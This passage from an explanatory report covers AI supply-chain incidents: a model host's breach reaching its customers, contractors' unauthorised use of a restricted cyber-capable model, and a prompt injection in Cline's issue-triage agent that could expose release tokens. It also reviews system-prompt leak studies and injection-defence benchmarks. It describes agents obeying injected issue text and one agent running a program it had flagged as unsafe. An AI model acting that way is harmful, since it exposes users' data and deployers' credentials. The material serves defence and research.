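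Notion responded about as fast as anyone could expect, but it could not recover chats that had already leaked. For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. That helps only if the text itself contains no identifying or secret information. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or API keys they had pasted into a chat.

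The Insights chats also show that a promise not to retain prompts may not cover all the data a host holds. Fireworks' default of not retaining prompts applied to its inference service, but the leaked transcripts belonged to a dataset for classification. A small firm that reads "zero data retention" on a host's website could easily assume that it covers both the service and such datasets.

### Cursor: from a storage key to developers' computers

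The damage spread furthest at Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes a chain of events that began with an access key Cursor had issued to Fireworks. The key gave access to a storage bucket of agent traces, which are records of what the agents read and did during users' coding sessions. Most of the traces were from 2025, and Cursor had permission to use them for training.

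Cursor had made the key read-only, so the intruder could not alter anything in the bucket. But a few of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. Starting with those, the intruder got into some of the online services Cursor used for its own work. There they found archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials, some of which users had sent to Cursor's support team.

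On 29 October the intruder used another stolen credential to put tampered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in Cursor's extension marketplace. The copies went into a cache, a store of files Cursor kept ready for download. The extension's original source never contained the malware, and Cursor says the attack did not exploit a flaw in Anthropic's product.

The tampered extension stayed available for about 11 hours. It tried to install a backdoor that would let the attacker log in to the developer's computer remotely, according to Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*. Cursor says at most 5,000 users could have received it. Cursor based that limit on requests for particular versions of the extension, so the number of infected computers may be much lower.

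Some of those developers presumably work at small firms that have never dealt with Fireworks. Like Vercel's customers, they were exposed through a supplier's supplier, and reviewing their own suppliers would probably not have revealed this.

Cursor could have broken this chain by removing the credentials from the traces before sharing them. It now scans more of its internal data for secrets and has tightened network restrictions so that, where possible, a stolen credential does not work from an unexpected location. Such a restriction would have blocked anyone using Fireworks' key from outside Fireworks' network, but perhaps not an intruder inside it.

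All three companies' losses followed the misuse Fireworks found on 6 October, but David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused them all. Reselling model access also does not clearly explain all the incidents. Developers' computers often contain model keys, so a reseller would have a reason to tamper with a coding tool. Images of drivers' licences are useful for identity fraud but have no obvious use to a reseller of model access. Perhaps the intruders took whatever they could sell, or perhaps more than one group was involved.

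### Braintrust, Railway and Zeabur

Fireworks was one of several intermediaries that had to deal with intruders in 2026. In May, Braintrust, a start-up whose platform companies use to monitor and evaluate AI models, asked every customer to replace the API keys they had stored with it. TechCrunch's *AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach* reports that the company had locked down a compromised account and knew of one affected customer. A spokesperson said there was "no evidence of a breach at this time", which seems to conflict with there being an affected customer. Asking everyone to replace their keys was still a cautious choice, and Context.ai failed to take the same precaution with its tokens in March.

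Railway and Zeabur, which host applications for developers much as Vercel does, had security incidents in October. Both held AI keys for many small firms, and Railway believed the intruders were after those keys. Fireworks reached a similar conclusion about its own intruders, though both companies could only infer what the intruders wanted.

### Small size or concentrated credentials?

Small size does not easily explain the Fireworks breach. The company had hundreds of employees and plenty of money. Uber is far larger and had alerts in place, but the intruder still reached its data.

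Concentration better explains why someone would attack Fireworks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that breaking into a company by hand costs a thief $20,000 in time and tools and works one time in ten, and that each customer's key sells for $200. An attack on the booking firm, which has one key, would bring in $20 on average, and an attack on a host holding keys for 10,000 such firms would bring in $200,000. Attacking the booking firm would lose money even if the break-in always worked. The host would have to cut the thief's chance of success below 1% to make an attack unprofitable.

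A host with 10,000 customers therefore needs much better security than any one of them would need alone. Fireworks had about 33 customers for each employee, and only some of those employees would have worked on security. Size may still matter, then, if it is measured as security effort relative to what the company holds. A firm of 300 people can count as large in a government survey but still have a small staff for the number of secrets it holds.

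Fireworks also had a commercial reason to protect its customers. Cursor moved all its inference elsewhere and Notion cut its connections, so Fireworks lost business as well as data. But Fireworks bears little of the harm to drivers and to developers with infected computers. Bloomberg reported in its story on the breach that Fireworks was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion. This is only weak evidence that investors didn't expect the breach to ruin the company, because the talks may have begun before the worst of the news.

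Concentration cannot be the whole explanation either, since a host with only one customer could have lost the same data. Uber's licence images and Cursor's traces were at risk because those companies had given a vendor access to them, and Cursor's failure to remove credentials turned a data leak into an attack on its users.

### Whether a small firm is safer with a host

In the $20,000 calculation, the booking firm is safer staying small and separate because attacking it isn't worth a person's time. But if AI agents can search for exposed servers at $5 per firm, the same one-in-ten chance of a $200 key makes the booking firm worth attacking too. Amazon's decoys recorded agents doing this kind of search, so small firms can rely less on going unnoticed.

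A host also doesn't have to be very secure to be the better choice. Suppose the host has a 20% chance of a break-in each year and each break-in exposes 2% of its customers, so the booking firm's yearly risk from the host is 0.4%. If running its own model server would add a 1% risk, the host is safer, even though its break-ins make the news about every five years. These figures are also invented, and the real ones are unknown. Fireworks says only that the intruder affected a "limited number of customer accounts".

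The breach's effects on customers support the same view, with some reservations. The three known victims had given Fireworks access to unusually sensitive data or sent it datasets to process. A small firm that only sent prompts would probably have lost at most some billing information, if Fireworks is right that its inference traffic did not leak. But large companies have to file breach notices and attract press coverage, while a small customer whose stored key was stolen might never appear in the news.

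Using a host replaces the risks of running the model but leaves those on the booking firm's own server. The firm also has to be ready to react to a warning. Notion disconnected overnight, but a firm of eight might not read the email until Monday. The firm has one advantage over a customer of a closed model, because several hosts may offer the same open-weight model and it could switch hosts without changing much of its product.

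For most small firms, a competent host looks safer than a model server that nobody maintains, provided they use the host for little more than inference. David recommends sending a vendor as little data as possible, limiting every key it receives and practising how to cut off its access quickly. The first two are realistic for a firm of eight. The booking firm would leave the patient's name and date of birth out of the prompt where the model doesn't need them, and would never store the calendar tokens with the host.

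## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: a restricted model reached through a vendor

In April 2026 a small online group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general sale because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. By contrast, the thief who took METR's key got models that any paying customer could use, and Fireworks mainly hosts models that anyone can download.

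### Restricted release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It was a general-purpose model, but it could find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and browsers with little human help. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's testing and safeguards, Mythos Preview reliably turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

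Outside testers also had it attack a simulated corporate network, a task they thought would take an expert more than 10 hours. No earlier model had completed it. The result suggested that Mythos Preview could carry out a whole attack by itself, at least on a small organisation with weak security and no active defenders, a description that fits many small deployers.

Anthropic therefore offered the model to organisations that would use it for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They used the model through Anthropic's API or one of three cloud platforms. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction.

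Restricting access let Anthropic relax another safeguard. Its classifiers monitored the model for cyber misuse but did not block the requests they flagged, because defenders testing a system often need to do what an attacker would. Anthropic planned to block many of the same requests in models it released generally. The list of permitted users was therefore the main safeguard against criminals using Mythos Preview for cyberattacks.

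### The group's account and Anthropic's statement

Two weeks after Anthropic announced the model, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. The story relied on documents and an anonymous source, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but most of the other details depend on the source's word.

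The source was apparently the member with the contractor access. According to the extracts quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, this person had permission to use Anthropic's models and related software for contract work evaluating them. Bloomberg did not name the company that provided the work. The group belonged to a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models, partly by using bots to search public websites. The group guessed Mythos Preview's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models, which the breach at Mercor had revealed.

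The source said the group wanted to play with new models and had not given Mythos Preview any cybersecurity tasks. They had asked it for things like simple websites, hoping Anthropic would not notice. The source also claimed the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models.

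Knowing a model's address should not be enough to use it, and the group also needed the contractor's access. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* gives the leaked format too much weight when it attributes the incident to the Mercor breach, and that breach to LiteLLM. If the source's account is right, the contractor's permission to evaluate some of Anthropic's models also worked for one the contractor was not supposed to use. As at Target, the larger company had decided how much a contractor could access.

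### How the investigation ended

Anthropic gave more detail in a risk report published on 14 August, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and had used models outside their assigned work. They worked for data-labelling vendors, which supply people to write or rate examples for training AI. This access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of them contractors could use it to reach Mythos Preview.

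Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks.

The Next Web does not connect these contractors with the Discord group, but the link is a fairly safe inference. The month, the model and the kind of vendor all match, and Bloomberg's story appeared exactly two weeks after the launch. Anthropic's account involves several contractors and a flaw that produced a key, while Bloomberg's source described one contractor and a guessed address. Both could be true, since using a hosted model requires a key as well as an address.

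The risk report also disclosed a larger problem on the platforms that contractors used to give feedback on models. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any of the platforms' traffic. Vendors vetted the roughly 50,000 people who had access, but Anthropic concluded that many vendors could not have screened out even a would-be attacker with basic technical training. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so nobody reviewed the flagged conversations.

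Anthropic later had another model search for harmful biological content in everything people had sent during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring about biology, but the search did not cover cyberattacks.

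The contractors who reached Mythos Preview also used it without any blocking by biological classifiers. In the system card, Anthropic had said it would apply those classifiers and control who was exempt. The contractors therefore faced fewer restrictions than ordinary Glasswing partners, who had permission to use the model.

Anthropic closed the route and corrected its February risk report, which had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low. The Next Web describes no new rules for how vendors screen their workers.

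### A capability that money could not buy

Unlike most thieves of model keys, the group got abilities that Anthropic would not have sold them. A stolen METR key to an unreleased model would also give a thief abilities they could not buy, and METR keeps those keys separate from its ordinary ones.

Revoking access also achieves more in this case, because someone who loses access to a restricted model has to find a new way in or wait for a comparable model to be released, while a reseller who loses one stolen key to a public model can switch to another. But this kind of theft can be harder to notice. A spending alert would catch the heavy use typical of LLMjacking, and a misuse classifier might catch an attempted cyberattack, but neither is likely to flag someone building a simple website.

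There is no public evidence that the group harmed anyone. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) says the malicious users in its cases from December 2025 to August 2026 used its less capable models, and that it found no malicious activity on Mythos. But Anthropic can only report misuse it notices, and it learned of this access only when someone told it. The source's assurances are also weak evidence, although a group planning attacks would have had little reason to give a reporter a demonstration.

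The timing could have made a more hostile group very dangerous. The group got in on the day Anthropic announced the programme, which was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking and fixing them had become the bottleneck. An attacker with the same model in April could have searched the same software before its owners had fixed most of these flaws.

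### Can a restricted release survive a long list of users?

David Lindner, the security chief at the software-security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*) that the leak was "bound to happen". He said that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely.

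The arithmetic is on his side. Suppose 100 people at each of 50 partners can use the model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a given month. These figures are invented. The chance of at least one leak that month is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

With 200 partners it rises to 86%. In June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to its original 50 or so. Each new one had to meet security requirements before getting access, which should lower the risk per person. But the risk per person would have to fall by three-quarters just to offset the growth in numbers.

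The April leak, however, came through vendors that helped to develop the models, not through the partners Lindner had in mind. Anthropic could not have prevented it by vetting all 50 partners perfectly. Anyone judging how restricted a model is therefore has to count contractors and the developer's own staff as well as the announced partners. Most of the 50,000 people on the feedback platforms presumably had no way to use Mythos Preview, but a flaw gave a few of them access.

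Lindner said that if a random Discord group could get in, the model had "already been breached by China". He offered no direct evidence. His worry is reasonable, since a state has more skill than such a group and would not show a reporter what it had done, but one group's success does not establish that another got in.

The best reply to Lindner is that a restricted release can leak and still provide much of its protection. A few people who have a model for two weeks can do less with it than everyone who would have it after a general release. The protection depends on how often leaks happen and how long they last. In the example with 200 partners, there would be about two leaks a month. If each lasted two weeks, on average one would be open at any time, and the restriction would do little to stop a determined attacker who could find it. If Anthropic caught each leak within a day, outsiders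 would have access on only about two days a month. Anthropic's 90-minute response in April was excellent, but it took far longer for anyone to tell the company about the leak.

This reply is weaker if the few people are skilled criminals. One person can run many agents at once, so the number of users is a poor guide to how much they can do. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens, so a thief spending as fast as the one who stole METR's key could get about 230 million tokens a day. METR took three weeks to notice that theft. A small group with that much access might find a serious flaw in widely used software, and they would still know about the flaw after losing access.

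The reply also depends on the model staying on servers where its developer can cut off access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after a US export order shut down newer versions in June, some early testers, including Cisco, kept their access to Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost it. A provider can remove users from the access list as well as add them, but removing them does not stop anyone who has copied the weights from running the model.

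Anthropic did not expect the restriction to last long. It wrote in June that many other companies would probably have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that no developer it knew of had safeguards good enough for a general release. Later that month it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards that block responses in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, according to a CNBC story reposted by Low (2026). If those safeguards work, someone who steals an ordinary Fable 5 key cannot use the most dangerous abilities, so security depends less on every customer keeping its key safe. Mythos Preview had no such protection against cyber misuse during the two weeks the contractors could use it.

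## Cline, 2026: prompt injection in a small company's agent

In December 2025, the start-up Cline, whose open-source coding assistant has more than 5 million installs, began using an AI agent to sort bug reports from the public. Anyone with a free GitHub account could give the agent instructions by filing a report, whereas the outsiders who reached Mythos Preview needed a contractor's access. For seven weeks, a malicious report could have led an intruder to the credentials Cline used to publish its software. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of one Cline product, but the public record does not establish that they got in through the agent.

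### From a bug report to the release credentials

Two first-hand accounts describe the flaw: Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found it. GitHub users report bugs by opening an "issue", a public post with a title and a description. On 21 December Cline added an automated job that passed each new issue to Anthropic's model Claude for a first response. Cline set the job to accept issues from any GitHub user and let Claude read and edit files, search the web and run shell commands. With shell commands, Claude could start almost any program on the machine where the job ran.

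The job copied the issue's title straight into the agent's prompt, so a title containing instructions could lead Claude to download and run a stranger's program. Khan tested this on his own copy of the project with Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline used, and Claude ran the program in every attempt.

Cline had taken some care to limit the agent's permissions on GitHub. The agent could read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. The only secret it could reach directly was the Anthropic API key used to pay for its work. A reseller of model access would have wanted that key, but Khan saw a greater danger in the cache, where GitHub stores files so that jobs don't have to download the same libraries every time.

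The issue job shared its cache with the job that built a test version of Cline every night. An intruder who could run programs in the issue job could leave tampered files in the cache for the nightly job to load. The nightly job held tokens meant for publishing test versions, but they also worked for real releases because Cline published both under the same names. An intruder could therefore have sent an update to every programmer whose editor installs new versions automatically.

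### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, through GitHub's private reporting feature and by email to Cline's security address. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed the company again on 7 February. The only response was a ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the job and started replacing its credentials.

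Cline replaced the tokens for two extension marketplaces correctly. For npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working. Staff checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working Cline credentials, including one for npm. He forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked all its earlier publishing tokens.

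At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the forgotten token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The release matched the previous one except for an added instruction to install OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI assistant. Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that the security company StepSecurity detected it 14 minutes later. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., almost eight hours after the tainted one. The tainted release had roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw*. As with LiteLLM, the number of people affected may be much smaller than the number of downloads.

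Cline describes the addition as benign and says OpenClaw poses no security risk. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but it can run commands with all the privileges of the person using the computer, and its main session has no sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can reach) by default, as Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research found in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). Few companies would want it on their programmers' machines without their knowledge. The intruder could have used the same token to publish a credential stealer like the one in LiteLLM.

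Cline has since removed the AI issue job and decided that any future version will have no shell access. Its GitHub release job now obtains a short-lived credential for each npm release, so there is no permanent token to steal or forget. When staff replace a credential, they must now check that the old one has stopped working. LiteLLM lacked such a check eight months later, when an attacker used a master key it had meant to revoke.

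### Did the injection lead to the release?

The first-hand accounts do not confirm that the attacker got the npm token by exploiting the prompt injection flaw. Cline explains the flaw and then reports that "a third party" used the token, without saying how that party obtained it. Khan writes that it was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw. Some write-ups, such as Rescana's (2026), state the link as fact.

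Fairly strong circumstantial evidence makes prompt injection the most likely explanation for the release, but it is unproven. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly job failed several times in a distinctive way, which Khan recognised as the trace of a cache-tampering tool he had published. The nightly job also held the token used on 17 February. But anyone who found another way to run a program in one of Cline's jobs could have tampered with the cache too. Khan calls the issue agent the most obvious path and says it is unclear whether the intruder used it.

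### Why a model follows a stranger's text

A chat model receives messages labeled by role, such as "system" for the deployer's standing instructions, "user" for the person typing and "tool" for search or database results. Developers train models to rank these roles, so that a system instruction overrides a user's request, which overrides a sentence on a web page. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy.

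The model has learned to tend to follow the ranking, but nothing in its construction enforces it, because the labels are part of the same stream of text as everything else. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites research suggesting that models judge where text comes from by its style as well as its label. An outsider who writes in the style of a system message may therefore get some of its authority.

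Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, looked for the cause inside the model. Before producing each new word, a model gives every earlier piece of text *i* a relevance score *sᵢ* and converts the scores into shares of its attention:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Because of the exponential, a piece that scores 2 points higher than another gets about 7.4 times as much attention. Yang and colleagues found that, early in an answer, attention shifted from the deployer's instruction to keep the prompt secret towards the attacker's request. They studied only attacks that extract a system prompt, and attention is an imperfect guide to what causes an answer. Still, the finding would help explain why deployers gain so little by adding a more forceful instruction.

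Even a model that ranked roles perfectly might have failed in Cline's case, because the job inserted the issue's title into the same message as Cline's own instructions, so both had the same role label. Pasting outside text into a template is the most natural way to write a prompt, and a programmer with no security training could easily do it without seeing a problem.

### The three conditions for theft

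An injected agent can steal data only if it reads text that an outsider can influence, has access to secrets or to tools that can reach them, and has some way to send information out. Cline's agent met all three conditions. It read titles written by strangers, could run commands on a machine that held an API key and shared a cache with the release job, and had internet access.

The route by which data can leave is often the hardest of the three to notice. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists several such routes, including any tool that can make a web request. A chat window that displays images can also leak data, because an image's web address can contain the stolen text. Restricting an agent to approved sites fails if an attacker can rent space on one of them. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a message planted in a public Slack channel made Slack's AI assistant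 leak data from private channels through a link.

The firm can control only which records the dental booking assistant can access, because the assistant has to read what patients write and its replies can leak data. If the firm's code searches for whatever name the model supplies, one message with an injected instruction might expose every patient's records. Restricting the code to the logged-in patient's records prevents this, since the instruction can then retrieve nothing that patient couldn't already see.

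These conditions apply to theft, but an agent that can cancel appointments can do plenty of damage without sending anything out. An assessment of the agent's access also has to include whatever its machine can affect. Cline's publishing tokens were in a different job from the agent, so checking only the agent's own permissions would have missed them.

### Tests of the usual defences

The most encouraging results for small firms come from *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses*, by Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026) at RMIT University in Melbourne. They built a platform that lets a business set up a customer-support chatbot without writing code. They tested it with one online shop, using 250 ordinary customer questions and 250 injection attempts adapted from an existing collection. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report for three models.

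| Defence | Attacks caught, of 250 | Genuine questions blocked, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 3 | 0 |
| Written rules in the prompt | 249 or 250 | 0 |
| A separate detection model | 204 | 1 |
| Both | 250 | 1 |

The first row counts how often a model recognised an attack without having been told to look for one, so it does not mean that nearly every attack did harm. The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the researchers had refined the written rules by repeatedly testing them against known kinds of attack, and the attacks in the test came from a fixed list. The researchers warn that the rules may not work as well for other businesses or against new attacks.

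A real attacker who fails can try something else. For *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that learned from each response. The attacker tried to extract three secrets from the system prompt of a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's safety filters off. The attacks came in rounds of ten and continued until the chatbot had revealed nearly everything or 500 rounds had passed.

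| Defence | Round of the critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening incoming messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Blocking answers that contain parts of the system prompt | None in 500 |

None of these defences had a critical leak in the first 25 rounds. The defence with rules at both ends had leaked only a fragment of its instructions, so a firm that stopped testing there would have thought it nearly secure.

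The output filter, the last defence, stopped all 15,000 attacks in three further runs, and Deep and colleagues conclude that it is the only defence that can be trusted. But the design made this result close to inevitable, because the filter blocked any answer that contained text from the system prompt, and the scoring counted a leak only when an answer contained such text. If a model had spelled out a secret letter by letter or encoded it, both the filter and the scoring would have missed the leak, as the researchers acknowledge. Most of them work at Swept AI, which sells tests of this kind, and the paper recommends its product.

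The defences they dismiss worked better in combination. With every defence except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst leak scored 0.10. Revealing a single secret would have scored 0.30, so none of the three secrets leaked word for word. Each of the combined defences had failed when used alone.

The filter also only blocks leaks of text that the firm can list in advance. It could stop the booking assistant from revealing an API key, but not from following an injected instruction to cancel Thursday's appointments.

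### Secrets in system prompts

It is safer to keep the key out of the prompt. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues gave each of the 363 models in the catalogue of OpenRouter, a gateway company, a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to persuade each model to reveal the code. It succeeded with 296 of the 346 models that were available and suitable for the test, or about 86%. More than half of the successful attempts involved a language other than English, most often French.

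A model counted as failing after one successful attack, and the agent could keep trying, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a model would fail with an ordinary user. The code was also meaningless, and a model might protect something that looked like a credit card number more carefully. The 50 models that didn't fail might have done so under a different attack. The catalogue includes many cheap, old or specialised models, but they are relevant here because a small firm trying to save money may well choose one.

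Yang and colleagues tested live products instead. They sampled 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms and sent them attack queries from public collections, repeating each query ten times. They counted a system prompt as leaked if the developer confirmed it, or if at least seven of the ten answers agreed and two researchers accepted the result. Overall, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked their system prompts, with rates between 81% and 93.5% on each platform.

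About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions meant to prevent leaks, so their developers knew about the danger. The instructions often failed, but judging whether they helped at all would require the same figure for applications that did not leak.

Most of the leaks revealed how the product worked, which a competitor might copy. Only 1.6% of the leaking applications, or about 17, exposed access secrets such as API keys. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put the key for a mapping service in the prompt. So for most small firms, a leaked system prompt is a nuisance. The few with a security problem could have avoided it by having their own code attach the key to requests. That would not have been enough to protect the key used by METR's agent, because the agent could run commands on the server that held it.

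### Agents built under stricter review

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues tested two proprietary agent products with the owners' permission and found mistakes similar to Cline's, although both products had gone through stricter development and review. This suggests that such mistakes are not limited to start-ups in a hurry.

The first product read GitHub issues and proposed fixes, much as Cline's agent did. A developer had to tag an issue before the agent would work on it, and the product's team regarded the tag as consent to anything the agent then did. But GitHub lets people write text that doesn't appear on the page, and the agent read that text too, so a developer could approve an issue without seeing the instructions hidden in it.

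The team had also limited the agent to a list of approved commands. Some of these had little-known options for starting other programs, and the testers used those options to take control of the agent's machine. From there they could reach storage that held copies of other customers' code. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from one of its own trusted services. Uber's alerts had missed the Fireworks intruder for much the same reason.

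The second product let customers build their own agents. Its model identified a program the testers requested as possibly unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. Customers could also run their own code through a testing feature that bypassed the model, so no improvement to the model would have prevented this.

Larger companies have also released products with prompt injection flaws. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose a company's data without anyone clicking on anything. Having a security team does not prevent such flaws. Cline's small size better explains the 39 days when nobody dealt with the report than the flaw itself, although Cline advertised compliance with a recognised security standard and should have had someone reading its security mail.

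### What the newest models achieve

Model developers distinguish direct injection, where the attacker types to the model, from indirect injection, where the attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else. The newest models resist direct attacks far better than indirect ones. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that an August update to the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol gave failure rates of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones.

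Anthropic's figures depend heavily on the task. Digital Applied (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's June 2026 system card, attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 in coding work, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

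Each company chooses its own attacks, so these numbers do not show which company's models are safer. Even one company's figures are hard to compare over time. VentureBeat reported in February that Opus 4.6 had resisted every attack in a coding test. Both of its successors scored lower, probably because the later tests were harder.

Outsiders still break every model they test seriously. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a public contest that Gray Swan ran with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. In it, 464 people made more than 272,000 indirect attacks on 13 leading models, trying to take over an agent without its user noticing, and every model failed at least once. PromptArmor, a security company, built its *FrontierBreach* benchmark around office work such as analysing a bond portfolio, and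 reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

### One attempt and a hundred

A failure rate of 1% sounds safe, but an attacker rarely has to stop after one attempt. By the same arithmetic as for the 1,000 deployers, the chance that at least one of 100 independent tries works is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after 24 indirect attacks on GPT-6 Sol, given its 2.87% failure rate, but would need almost 7,000 direct attacks, where the failure rate is 0.01%.

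Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 show how much this matters. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, a single attack worked 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten would succeed 86% of the time. The measured rate was only 78.6% after 200 tries, or 57.1% with the safeguards on, according to VentureBeat. Presumably attacks worked easily on some tasks and almost always failed on others. The formula exaggerates the danger in this case, but the single-attempt figure still understates the risk over 200 tries by a factor of more than four.

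The 2.87% failure rate is also an average, so it could mean that every attack works occasionally or that a few attacks work every time. If a few always work, an attacker who finds one can use it against every firm that runs the same model in a similar way, and the first malicious message sent to the booking firm could succeed.

Attackers can also practise where the defender can't see them. Khan tested his attack on his own copy of Cline's project, so Cline's staff had no failed attempts to notice. Eykholt and colleagues point out that attackers could have rehearsed against the GitHub assistant in their own projects, and that the assistant gave detailed feedback even when an attack failed. Limiting messages per user helps the booking firm against someone experimenting on its live chatbot, but not against someone who already has a working attack.

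### What a better model cannot fix

An agent running on a better model is less likely to follow an outsider's instructions, and a small firm can switch models by changing one line in its settings. Opus 4.5 ran the stranger's program in all of Khan's tests. If Fable 5's coding result carries over to a job like Cline's, most such attempts would now fail. Few other security measures give a firm of eight people as much protection for as little work. The provider may also use classifiers to screen for injected instructions.

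OpenAI warned in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models have improved a great deal since he wrote that, but none of the 13 in Gray Swan's contest was secure against these attacks.

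The deployer's design determines what happens when an attack succeeds. Khan recommended protections that do not depend on how well the model resists injection. He advised Cline to let its agent only read files and use the few commands it needed for handling issues. An agent with those limits could still have followed a malicious issue title and posted a foolish comment or mislabelled a bug, but it could not have run an attacker's program. He also advised Cline to keep the shared cache out of its release jobs and to publish test versions under a separate name, so that a token for one could not publish the other.

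Some researchers build the separation into the agent itself. In CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, one model plans the work from the user's request alone, while another reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. Ordinary code then checks where each piece of data came from before a tool may use it. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that Multi-CaMeL, a version for groups of cooperating agents, blocked every attack on one benchmark. On another benchmark, its task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of agents with individual safeguards. The booking firm could probably accept that loss, but it would need someone to build the system.

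### Components or advice

Eykholt and colleagues argue that agents have become too complicated for typical developers to secure, and that researchers should give developers "plug-and-play" security tools, such as a ready-made sandbox, instead of more instructions on writing secure software. This applies especially to small firms. Xie and colleagues found that the small businesses they dealt with often had no developers of their own and knew little about injection.

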